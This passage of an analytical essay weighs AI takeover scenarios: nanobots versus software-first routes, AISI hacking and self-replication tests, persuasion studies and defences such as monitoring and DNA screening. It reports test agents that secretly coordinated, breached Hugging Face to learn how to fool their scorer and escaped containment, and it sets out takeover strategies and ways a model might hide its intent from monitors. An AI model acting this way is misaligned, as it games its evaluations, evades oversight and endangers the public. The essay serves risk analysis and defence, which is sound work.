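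In Drexler's route from proteins to tougher machinery, though, many of the tests would have to wait for earlier ones, because each generation of tools builds the next. With the 72-hour deliveries of the 2008 scenario, fifty generations would take at least 150 days, much longer than Yudkowsky's week but much shorter than titotal's decades. An AI might replace the deliveries with something faster after a few generations, but it might also need several attempts at each generation. The phages are also an easy case, because each design stayed fairly close to a virus that already worked, and a successful phage is easy to detect because it kills bacteria.

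### Robot laboratories and human hands

Automated laboratories weaken one side of titotal's dilemma, since an AI might be able to rent a laboratory instead of having one built. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper recipes for making proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next set. The project tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by about 40 percent.

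Most of the effort went into testing, which was done in enormous parallel batches. Testing in parallel is one of the shortcuts Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but the achievement depended on equipment that people had spent years developing. People also still prepared and loaded the chemicals. The robots handled small amounts of liquid, which would suit the early protein stage of a nanobot project. Placing atoms on a surface in a high vacuum would need quite different equipment.

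Without robots, the AI has to direct people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted a set of standard tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading chatbots of summer 2025.

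Only 5.2 percent of the chatbot group completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did better on some measures. About 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from somewhat less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

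Practical work took most of the time, but faulty instructions added to the difficulty. For DNA assembly, the chatbots often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching. Experts and experienced forecasters had badly underestimated how hard the work was, predicting that 27 percent of the chatbot group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish.

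The trial provides little evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The chatbots it tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case. Few participants finished, even with established procedures, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the chatbots. An AI with money could also hire trained technicians. The trial is more relevant to the unwitting helper in the 2008 scenario, who would be a novice following instructions. Mixing a few vials is much easier than growing cells for weeks, but if the first mixture failed, the helper would have to notice and describe what had gone wrong.

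### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a database of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer what it is for. Companies may also check who the customer is. In many countries these checks are voluntary.

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. Before publishing, the team worked with screening providers on a fix, and the updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so the results do not show how many would have been harmful.

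The proteins in Yudkowsky's scenario would be harder for this kind of screening to catch, because they would be parts of a new machine and might not resemble any known toxin. *From prompts to genomes* notes that, for AI-designed sequences in general, comparison with known sequences becomes less informative as designs become more novel, and gives this as a reason for more laboratory testing and safety assessment. Checks on the customer would still work, since they do not depend on what the protein looks like.

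How effective screening could be therefore depends partly on how much experimentation the AI needs. If one order were enough, a company would have only one chance to notice something odd. If the AI needed fifty rounds of experiments, it would have to keep placing orders for months, and someone would have to keep sending it the results.

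## Can an AI that starts with only computers win and last?

An AI would need hardware to run on, money and people who kept helping it, whether it spent months ordering proteins or never used a laboratory. Researchers now have a fair amount of evidence about whether AIs can break into computers, some about whether they can persuade people, and very little about whether they could keep a data centre running without human workers.

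### Breaking in and staying in

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

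AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI designed "Cooling Tower" around the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

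AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure its full ability.

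In the network simulations, though, AISI told the models to attack and gave them a way in. Nobody defended the networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say how it would do against good defences. An AI attempting a takeover would try hard to avoid alarms, because a single one could get it shut down. It could choose easy targets, but the easiest are mostly old office machines without the chips that a large model needs. The computers it would most want are in data centres, whose owners usually guard them better.

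An AI that wanted to survive would also have to copy itself to new hardware and remain there. AISI's RepliBench tests cover separate parts of this process, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI found that on 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to manage the whole process in real-world conditions.

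A model that cannot do every part of these tests probably cannot copy itself, but as AISI points out, a model that passed every part might still fail at the whole. If the job had four stages and an AI had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. The scores are more than a year old and probably too low for today's models, which are much better at hacking.

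### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been using the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it had never released (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

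Two employees of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

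The agents were trying to pass a test. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a particular flaw in a program, but some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours the agents had found a way to cheat and get the hidden text for any task. They thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

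In late July, Fortune (2026) reported a simpler motive, that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the later reports are consistent with that.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details. The attack peaked on 11 July and then faded because many agents, including those coordinating it, had reached the end of their runs, and because the agents had found little that helped them with the scorer. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and some of the agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to start shutting down the tests, and a day later they linked the agents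 to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI had missed.

The cooperation is more important than the break-in for software-first scenarios. Karnofsky assumed cooperation without explaining it. These agents had separate tasks and no instruction to cooperate, yet some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

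But this was an easy case for cooperation, since the agents shared a problem and nearly all ran on the same model. About 5 percent of the activity came from OpenAI's other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a shorter summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate. Even these agents got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

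The agents were not attempting a takeover. They sought neither lasting independence nor power over people, and Greenblatt notes that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. More careful agents might have stayed hidden for longer, but to last, they would also have needed somewhere to run other than OpenAI's servers, which these agents always depended on. Later agents could build on messages that earlier ones had left, so the group outlasted many of its members, but OpenAI could still stop the tests.

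The evidence is also limited because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, and had to let the company remove confidential information from their report. But they noted where it had done so, and OpenAI did not pay them.

### Talking people round

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need human allies, and the ones in *AI 2027* need officials who trust them. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

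The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AIs still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers estimated that none of the 275 people they assessed individually in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the average AI.

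The AIs seem to have won mainly by saying more. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AIs' replies to human length and speed, the AIs did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

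The fourth experiment is a small test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. This counts against the prediction, though giving away up to a pound is only mildly against one's interests.

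Most of the persuasion also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to an AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

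An AI that needed someone to mix a few vials on one afternoon would not need its persuasion to last. An ally who rented buildings and ran servers for years would need regular conversations. An AI could easily supply them, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repetition sustains the effect. They also point out that their participants were volunteers who communicated with strangers only by text. An employee whom an AI wanted to recruit could ask colleagues and family for advice, and they might be more persuasive than any stranger.

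An AI's average persuasiveness matters less if it needs only a few helpers. If it approached ten million people and won over one in 100,000, it would have 100 helpers. But if one person in 1,000 reported the approach, the authorities would have 10,000 reports. Mass recruitment would therefore make it hard to stay hidden, and the AI would probably do better to buy ordinary services from people such as couriers and landlords, who would not have to believe in its cause.

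### Money, authority and machinery

Buying services has become easier for AIs because people are connecting them to financial systems. AISI looked at more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that let AI models do financial work. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools could carry out transactions rather than only read data, although AISI did not check that they all worked as advertised. This further weakens Noah Smith's 2023 objection about banking.

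An AI that worked inside institutions might not need to persuade or pay anyone. A police officer whose computer shows an arrest warrant will usually make the arrest, and most employees carry out instructions without asking who originated them. An AI that controlled the records could use that obedience, but people would obey less reliably once they noticed that the records were wrong, for instance when the arrested person appeared in court.

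An AI could do damage through machinery on a network, as Stuxnet showed, and the Cooling Tower result suggests that models are getting better at reaching such machinery. But governing a city takes much more than the ability to black it out, and governments would still have soldiers and bombs. An AI that ruled one country through a human figurehead might get control of that country's weapons. It would then face other countries, some of them with nuclear weapons, and the same method might not work in their different political systems.

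One reply is that competition would push those countries to depend on AI too, so few independent governments might be left by the time of any confrontation. That is plausible over a decade or two but much harder to believe over a few months. The strength of the software-first case here therefore depends on how much people have handed over to AI before the conflict starts, which none of the experiments measures.

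### The people behind the hardware

Even if an AI overcame resistance by releasing diseases that killed nearly everyone, it would almost immediately have trouble keeping its computers running. Gas power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and backup generators usually carry enough for a few days. Solar panels might last 25 to 30 years, but the computers would fail sooner. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would be working after seven years. Making new chips at today's standard requires lithography machines sold only by ASML, a Dutch company that buys parts from thousands of others. A nuclear war would be worse for the AI because it would destroy many of the factories needed to make chips at once.

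One conclusion is that to survive after killing everyone, an AI would first need machines that could do all the necessary physical work without human help. Molecular nanotechnology would be ideal, if it worked as Yudkowsky describes. Without it, an AI would need a longer plan. It might take over a country through human figureheads, build a partly underground robot economy there, and only then attack everyone else with several diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

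The building phase is the weakest part of that plan. A robot economy large enough to make its own chips would be very hard to hide, and other governments could bomb it before it was ready. Some versions allow about a year for this phase, which seems very optimistic for the AI, since *AI 2027* allows about two years with the American and Chinese governments helping.

A second argument is that replacing people would be a mistake even for an AI that disliked them. People already run the mines, foundries and chip factories, and they will do it for pay. To do without them, an AI would have to take over every stage from digging up quartz to assembling servers. Meanwhile, other developers would build other AIs, some of which might defend humans. A similar objection applies to the nanobot scenarios. A single nanobot is far too small to run the AI, so somebody would have to connect the first nanofactory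 to something the AI controls. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the connection is a speaker attached to a beaker, so the helper would have to do a little more than mix vials.

This is a good argument against a sudden attack but a much weaker one against takeover. An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge. The argument also applies only while the AI needs them. A hostile AI could cooperate as willingly as a friendly one while periodically checking whether it still needed human workers.

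### Workers, robots or scrap

The simplest way for an AI to keep its hardware running is to let people maintain it, and they might not know that they were helping the AI. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal software service they had been using to communicate, and it stopped working. Staff repaired it because their own work depended on it, and within days agents had set up a new message board on the repaired version. A group of agents that stayed hidden inside an AI company could benefit in the same way on a larger scale. The company would pay for the chips and electricity, and might even assign the agents to build their own successors.

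Coercion is less promising. Rulers have run mines and plantations with forced labour, but making chips takes thousands of specialists, and any of them could ruin a batch on purpose without anyone being able to prove it. Close supervision would catch some of this sabotage, but paying the specialists well would probably be cheaper. Either way, people would keep some power over the AI because they could stop working.

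The AI could get rid of that power by waiting for robots. It would not have to build them in secret, because companies would buy them if they could maintain a data centre more cheaply than technicians. People would help with whatever the robots could not yet do. Robots might then spread to power stations, mines and finally the factories that make robots. This is the most convincing reply, because each purchase would make commercial sense to the buyer. However, the process would be slow, and it would fail if people kept enough human workers in essential jobs.

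Waiting is also risky for the AI. Developers replace their models often, so a model that planned to act in five years would have to survive inside its successors or persuade them to share its aims. Rivals might also act first, or somebody might discover the plan.

An AI in more of a hurry could try to rely on scrap. It would start with whatever robots survived, a rooftop of solar panels and the contents of abandoned cities, and use the robots to build more. If 1,000 robots could double their number every year, there would be about a million after ten years. But each robot built from salvaged car parts would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, and the original robots would keep wearing out.

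Chips would be the hardest thing to replace, though the AI might not need ASML's machines. It could draw circuits with electron beams, which is too slow for manufacturers who have to make a profit but requires simpler equipment. Until then it would rely on existing chips, and how long they lasted would depend on how many it takes to control a robot. If each robot needed thousands of the best ones, the AI might run out before it could make more. If a few were enough, the chips salvaged from one large city could last for decades. Nobody knows how many a robot would need to repair unfamiliar machines, so this plan would be risky, and a careful AI would prefer to wait.

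### Robots in 2026

Today's robots could not take over this work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, and about 4.7 million in use worldwide. Most are arms that repeat a few movements in one place, to weld car bodies, for example. Humanoid robots are the closest to a general-purpose replacement for a worker, but industry estimates of 2025 shipments are only a little above 10,000.

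In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. That is 12 million a year, over 20 times as many as all the industrial robots that factories installed in 2024 and roughly a thousand times the number of humanoids shipped in 2025. Humanoid production would have to double about ten times to reach that level, which would take until the mid-2030s at one doubling a year. Wartime governments have expanded factories faster than that, but they were making things engineers already knew how to make.

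The number of robots also doesn't measure their skill. The jobs that the Understanding AI essay listed, such as repairing power lines and replacing failed servers, happen in awkward places where every fault is a little different. Better AI could improve a robot's judgement quickly, perhaps overnight through a software update, but somebody would still have to design and manufacture better hands or a longer-lasting battery.

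### What nanobots would replace

Of the three tasks, nanobots matter most for keeping the hardware running. An AI can steal computing power or earn money without them, and it could kill a great many people with an engineered disease. But no existing technology can replace several billion people and the industries they run. A nanofactory that copied itself from common materials would replace them, and would meet the RAND team's condition that the AI keep running without human maintainers.

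To replace its failing servers, an AI would need a general-purpose nanotechnology factory that could make computers and power supplies. This is the version of nanotechnology with the weakest evidence behind it. Mirror-image bacteria, or airborne machines that only killed people, would not help with this task.

Without such a factory, an AI that starts with only computers has to rely on people or robots. If people keep working, the AI might rule them, but it could not kill them all, and they would have some chance of taking back control. If robots replace them, the AI could survive human extinction, but only after years of construction that people would mostly have to pay for and carry out.

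## Which scenario gives warning, and which defences apply

An AI that has to wait for people to build its robots would be exposed to discovery for years, while an AI with nanobots might need only a week. For anyone deciding what to do about AI, this difference in time matters at least as much as the difference in technology, because it affects whether people could correct their mistakes with AI, which is how they have made most other technologies safe.

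### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin* argues that people will not get that chance. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals and behaviour that people intend. Yudkowsky thinks it has to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI that is capable of killing everyone. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI that is not aligned kills everyone.
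2. Nobody is left to learn from the mistake, so there is no second try.
3. Developers can practise on weaker AIs, but some problems will appear only in stronger ones, or will return after a patch seemed to fix them.
4. Methods developed on weak AIs therefore have to work the first time on a strong one.

Yudkowsky thinks people would find out which alignment ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His main example of a problem that appears late is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Any alignment problem that appears after this one will first show up in AIs that can already deceive the people testing them. He would guess that about half of alignment problems do, but only in the absence of other information, so the fraction has little weight.

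The nanobot scenario mainly supports the claims that everyone dies and that nobody gets a second try, because the attack is sudden and complete and the AI has no reason to keep anyone alive. But Yudkowsky lists several kinds of AI that would make a try critical, and some of them do not need nanobots. One could break into enough computers to build an AI smarter than itself. Another could manipulate people as if they were machinery, and would need only some way to communicate with them. Without something like a nanofactory, though, either might still need years to win, and people might stop it.

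The argument that some mistakes are permanent doesn't depend on nanobots. An AI with lasting control could prevent a second try without killing anyone. In *AI 2027*, people lose control over many months, long before the AI attacks. But if an AI moved too early, people might defeat it, and they would then know much more about the danger. Someone who rejects nanobots can still believe in a point of no return, but has less reason to expect the first serious failure to be beyond it.

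### What people learned from the summer of 2026

If Christiano is right that weaker AIs will be able to do easier things first, some will probably misbehave before any can take over. The attack on Hugging Face was an example of this, and it shows how much a company will change after such a failure.

OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, and did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reports that OpenAI then stopped running its best models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each project before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and extended monitoring to all tests and all trial-and-error training in which its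 more capable models used tools. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity, a substantial amount for a company that is short of chips.

In September another OpenAI model got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from it. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week after the attack peaked to link it to its own agents. The company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

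OpenAI also tested the new system on a simulation of the July incident. It reported that the system could have raised an alarm about half an hour after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging its own system on an incident it had already studied. The September escape is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. The escape also fits Yudkowsky's warning that problems can return after a first patch, since the model got out despite two months of work on containment.

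By November OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without live access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that teams of its strongest models now continuously try to break out of the research system, so that staff can find weaknesses first. The company had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

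Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests.

There is also evidence that OpenAI learned less than it should have. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company saw its problem as "mostly prosaic" and published almost none of the models' reasoning. His criticism is fair, because better containment does not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as unethical.

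OpenAI has also done some work on the models' motives. It says it now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of training, and in October it revised the document that describes how its models should behave. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

Some lawmakers had acted before the incident. In November 2025, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, noted that a Californian law, a bill in the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all addressed loss of control. Companies that sign the European code commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of the model's involvement. These breaches include a model copying itself out of secure storage.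 Such rules help because people must hear about a small failure before they can treat it as a warning.

### An AI that waits

A capable AI that waited for a good opportunity might give no such warning. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but a patient AI would do its work well until it was strong enough to win, as most of the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do.

OpenAI's monitors examine what a model does, what it writes while reasoning, and patterns in its internal activity. The company acknowledges that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. Training that punishes visible signs of cheating could therefore produce a model that cheats without those signs. Detectors of internal activity might still work, but researchers have few if any real examples of an AI patiently plotting a takeover to test them on.

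A period without incidents is hard to interpret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new AI is secretly hostile, and that a hostile AI would have a 50 percent chance of giving itself away within a year. After a quiet year, the estimate that the AI is hostile should fall to about 33 percent. But if a hostile AI had only a 1 percent chance of giving itself away in that time, the estimate should hardly change.

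A software-first takeover would probably give more warning, because the AIs would have to stay hidden for longer. Yudkowsky's AI has to keep its secret for perhaps a few weeks, while Karnofsky's many copies, and the less careful versions before them, might have to keep theirs for years. This wouldn't apply if people handed over power willingly, as in *AI 2027*, because the AI would then have little to hide. When people lose influence gradually, everyone might be able to see it happening without any incident alarming enough to make them stop.

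### Five defences

The choice of scenario affects which precautions are worth paying for:

| Defence | Use against nanobots | Use against a software-first takeover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights and computing clusters | Could stop the AI from contacting a laboratory | Could stop it from stealing a copy of itself or using hidden servers | Does little once a company gives the AI wide access |
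| Monitoring AI agents | Could reveal the plan or the order | Could reveal hacking, recruitment and plotting between copies | A capable AI might hide its intentions |
| Screening DNA orders | Might block the first proteins | Could block an engineered disease | New molecules may not resemble known dangers |
| Pandemic preparedness | Little, if the machines stay hidden until they kill | Could limit deaths from an engineered disease | Does not stop hacking, robots or political influence |
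| Limits on building superintelligence | Would prevent the AI that the scenario requires | Would prevent the versions that require superintelligence | Needs worldwide enforcement, and may still allow human-level AIs |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Under the European code, companies commit to encrypting unreleased weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them. These measures might have stopped Sable from stealing a copy of itself, but the AI in *AI 2027* never needs to steal one.

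Monitoring could help in the nanobot scenario because proteins take days to make and deliver, even though emailing an order takes only a second. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause it if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Someone who discovered a suspicious order within an hour could still cancel it, though recognising it as suspicious would be hard.

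Pandemic preparedness includes detecting new diseases early, making vaccines quickly and storing protective equipment. All of this would make the diseases in the Sable story and *AI 2027* less deadly. A good respirator would probably also filter out machines a thousandth of a millimetre across, but in *AGI Ruin* nobody knows to wear one.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which follows fairly directly from the lower-bound argument. DNA screening blocks one route to takeover that people had thought of, but a superintelligence might find another. A halt does not require anyone to predict which route a superintelligence would use.

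They also want the halt to cover everyone. *AGI Ruin* argues that an agreement among the leading developers would only delay the danger, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker groups could build the same thing. Yudkowsky expected about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. By his account, the danger would stop growing only if hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

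The speed of the takeover technology also affects how useful a partial agreement is. Suppose ten groups of countries have equal resources and nine of them restrict AI. If an AI economy in the remaining group doubled every week, as nanofactories might allow, it would grow from a tenth of the ten groups' original total to the size of that total in a little over three weeks. If it doubled every year, as *AI 2027* estimates, this would take more than three years, and the other nine groups would have a reasonable chance of responding.

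A halt would also have by far the greatest downside of these defences, since people would lose whatever good a superintelligence might have done. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help against any attacker, and Vermeer opposes a shutdown for similar reasons. Their position makes sense if an AI would have only a few workable routes to power and people could obstruct most of them. Someone who accepts the lower-bound argument will not expect such measures to stop a superintelligence, but should still support those with smaller downsides, because they could hinder human attackers and AIs that are not yet superintelligent.

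### What official documents list as catastrophic risks

Official lists of AI risks fit the software-first scenarios better than the nanobot ones. The European code requires companies to assess four specified risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Molecular nanotechnology is not on the list, though companies must also look for other risks to public health and safety and could include it there.

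OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets European and Californian requirements, and OpenAI describes it as covering much the same risks. The company's own rules for dangerous capabilities are in a separate document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It has three "tracked" categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five more are "research" categories, which OpenAI is still studying:

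- acting for long periods without human direction
- deliberately doing badly on tests
- copying itself, gaining resources and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons

None of the eight is molecular nanotechnology. The ability to copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown is a major part of Karnofsky's scenario, but OpenAI left it off the tracked list because it did not think its account of how this would cause harm was mature enough. So even in the software-first scenario, only some parts get full treatment, chiefly hacking and biological weapons.

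Nanotechnology may be missing from the dangers OpenAI tracks because two of the criteria for tracking are hard to meet. OpenAI must be able to identify a plausible path to the harm and measure how close a model is to causing it. Scientists disagree about whether such a path exists for nanobots, and it would be very hard to test whether a model could build a nanofactory when nobody knows how to build one. A nanobot attack would easily meet the other criteria, which require the harm to be severe, impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy.

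The omission may matter less than it seems. An AI able to invent nanobots would almost certainly be a superhuman research scientist, and OpenAI counts such an AI as having reached the "Critical" level of self-improvement. At that level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This applies whatever the AI might invent, so OpenAI would not need to take a position on diamondoid nanobots.

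The halt's weakness is that it ends when OpenAI decides its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had first reported that possibility less than a month earlier.

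## Do vivid scenarios inform or mislead?

OpenAI's rules for a self-improving AI apply regardless of what the AI might invent. Writers who want to warn the public find it harder to leave the inventions out, because people reasonably ask how a computer program could kill them. Any answer has to include some details, and readers often misunderstand their purpose.

### Three uses of an example

A locksmith who opens a customer's front door with a hairpin might be making any of three points. Burglars will probably use hairpins (a forecast), someone can open this lock without a key (a proof that a route exists), or a professional burglar could do at least this well (a lower bound). People who describe an AI takeover can mean the same three things:

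| Use | What the writer claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Events will probably go roughly like this | Evidence that any step is unlikely |
| Proof that a route exists | This plan could work if an AI tried it | Evidence that a step would fail |
| Lower bound | A superintelligence would have a plan at least as good as this one | Evidence that a step would fail, though the next best plan then becomes the minimum |

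In 2014 MIRI posted *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* on the forum LessWrong, asking for possible routes to an AI takeover, and some readers judged the request as if it were about forecasts. The post quoted Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario and asked what an AI could do without it. MIRI wanted ways to go from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources, using technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years. The post added, "Limited involvement of advanced nanotechnology and quantum computers would be appreciated." MIRI also welcomed partial ideas, such as a way to take control of a self-driving car.

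One reader called this a request for scary stories and said a proper analysis would start with a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's motives, and the energy and computing power it needed. Someone else pointed out that governments often ask experts to imagine worst cases to help reduce the risks. A sceptic answered that such exercises also start from a long list of conditions, and that no AI risk scenario would happen in the near future.

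The sceptics were right about forecasts, because nobody can put a probability on a story without knowing what it assumes. But a partial route to takeover can be worth guarding against before anyone knows how likely it is. MIRI's other reason for asking was that concrete pictures of doom are probably more motivating than abstract arguments. The sceptics had a better case against this reason, because a story that frightens people may not help them prepare.

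Readers can also mistake a lower bound on an AI's abilities for a proof that it could kill many people, and this mistake is harder to spot. In 2023 a commenter advised Yudkowsky to talk about ten engineered pandemics a month instead of nanobots, since these would require little beyond existing biology. Pandemics would show equally well that an AI could kill a great many people. Yudkowsky replied that they could not replace nanotechnology in his argument, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers on. He was using nanotechnology as a lower bound on everything the AI could do, including maintaining its own computers. The commenter noted that the version Yudkowsky had posted on Twitter was explicitly about killing people, so the misunderstanding was partly Yudkowsky's fault.

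A writer can also turn a lower bound into a forecast without noticing. Another reader told Yudkowsky that they had always taken "nanotech" to stand for whatever a superintelligence might invent, which seemed fair. But Yudkowsky was now discussing it as a practical job for a narrow AI, one with limited abilities. For that to work, nanotechnology in particular would have to be good enough for the job, and an AI would have to be able to design it without thinking about minds. The reader asked how anyone could know this. Treating nanotechnology as a stand-in for unknown inventions doesn't settle the question, because those inventions might require the thinking about minds that a narrow AI is supposed to avoid.

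### Why details persuade

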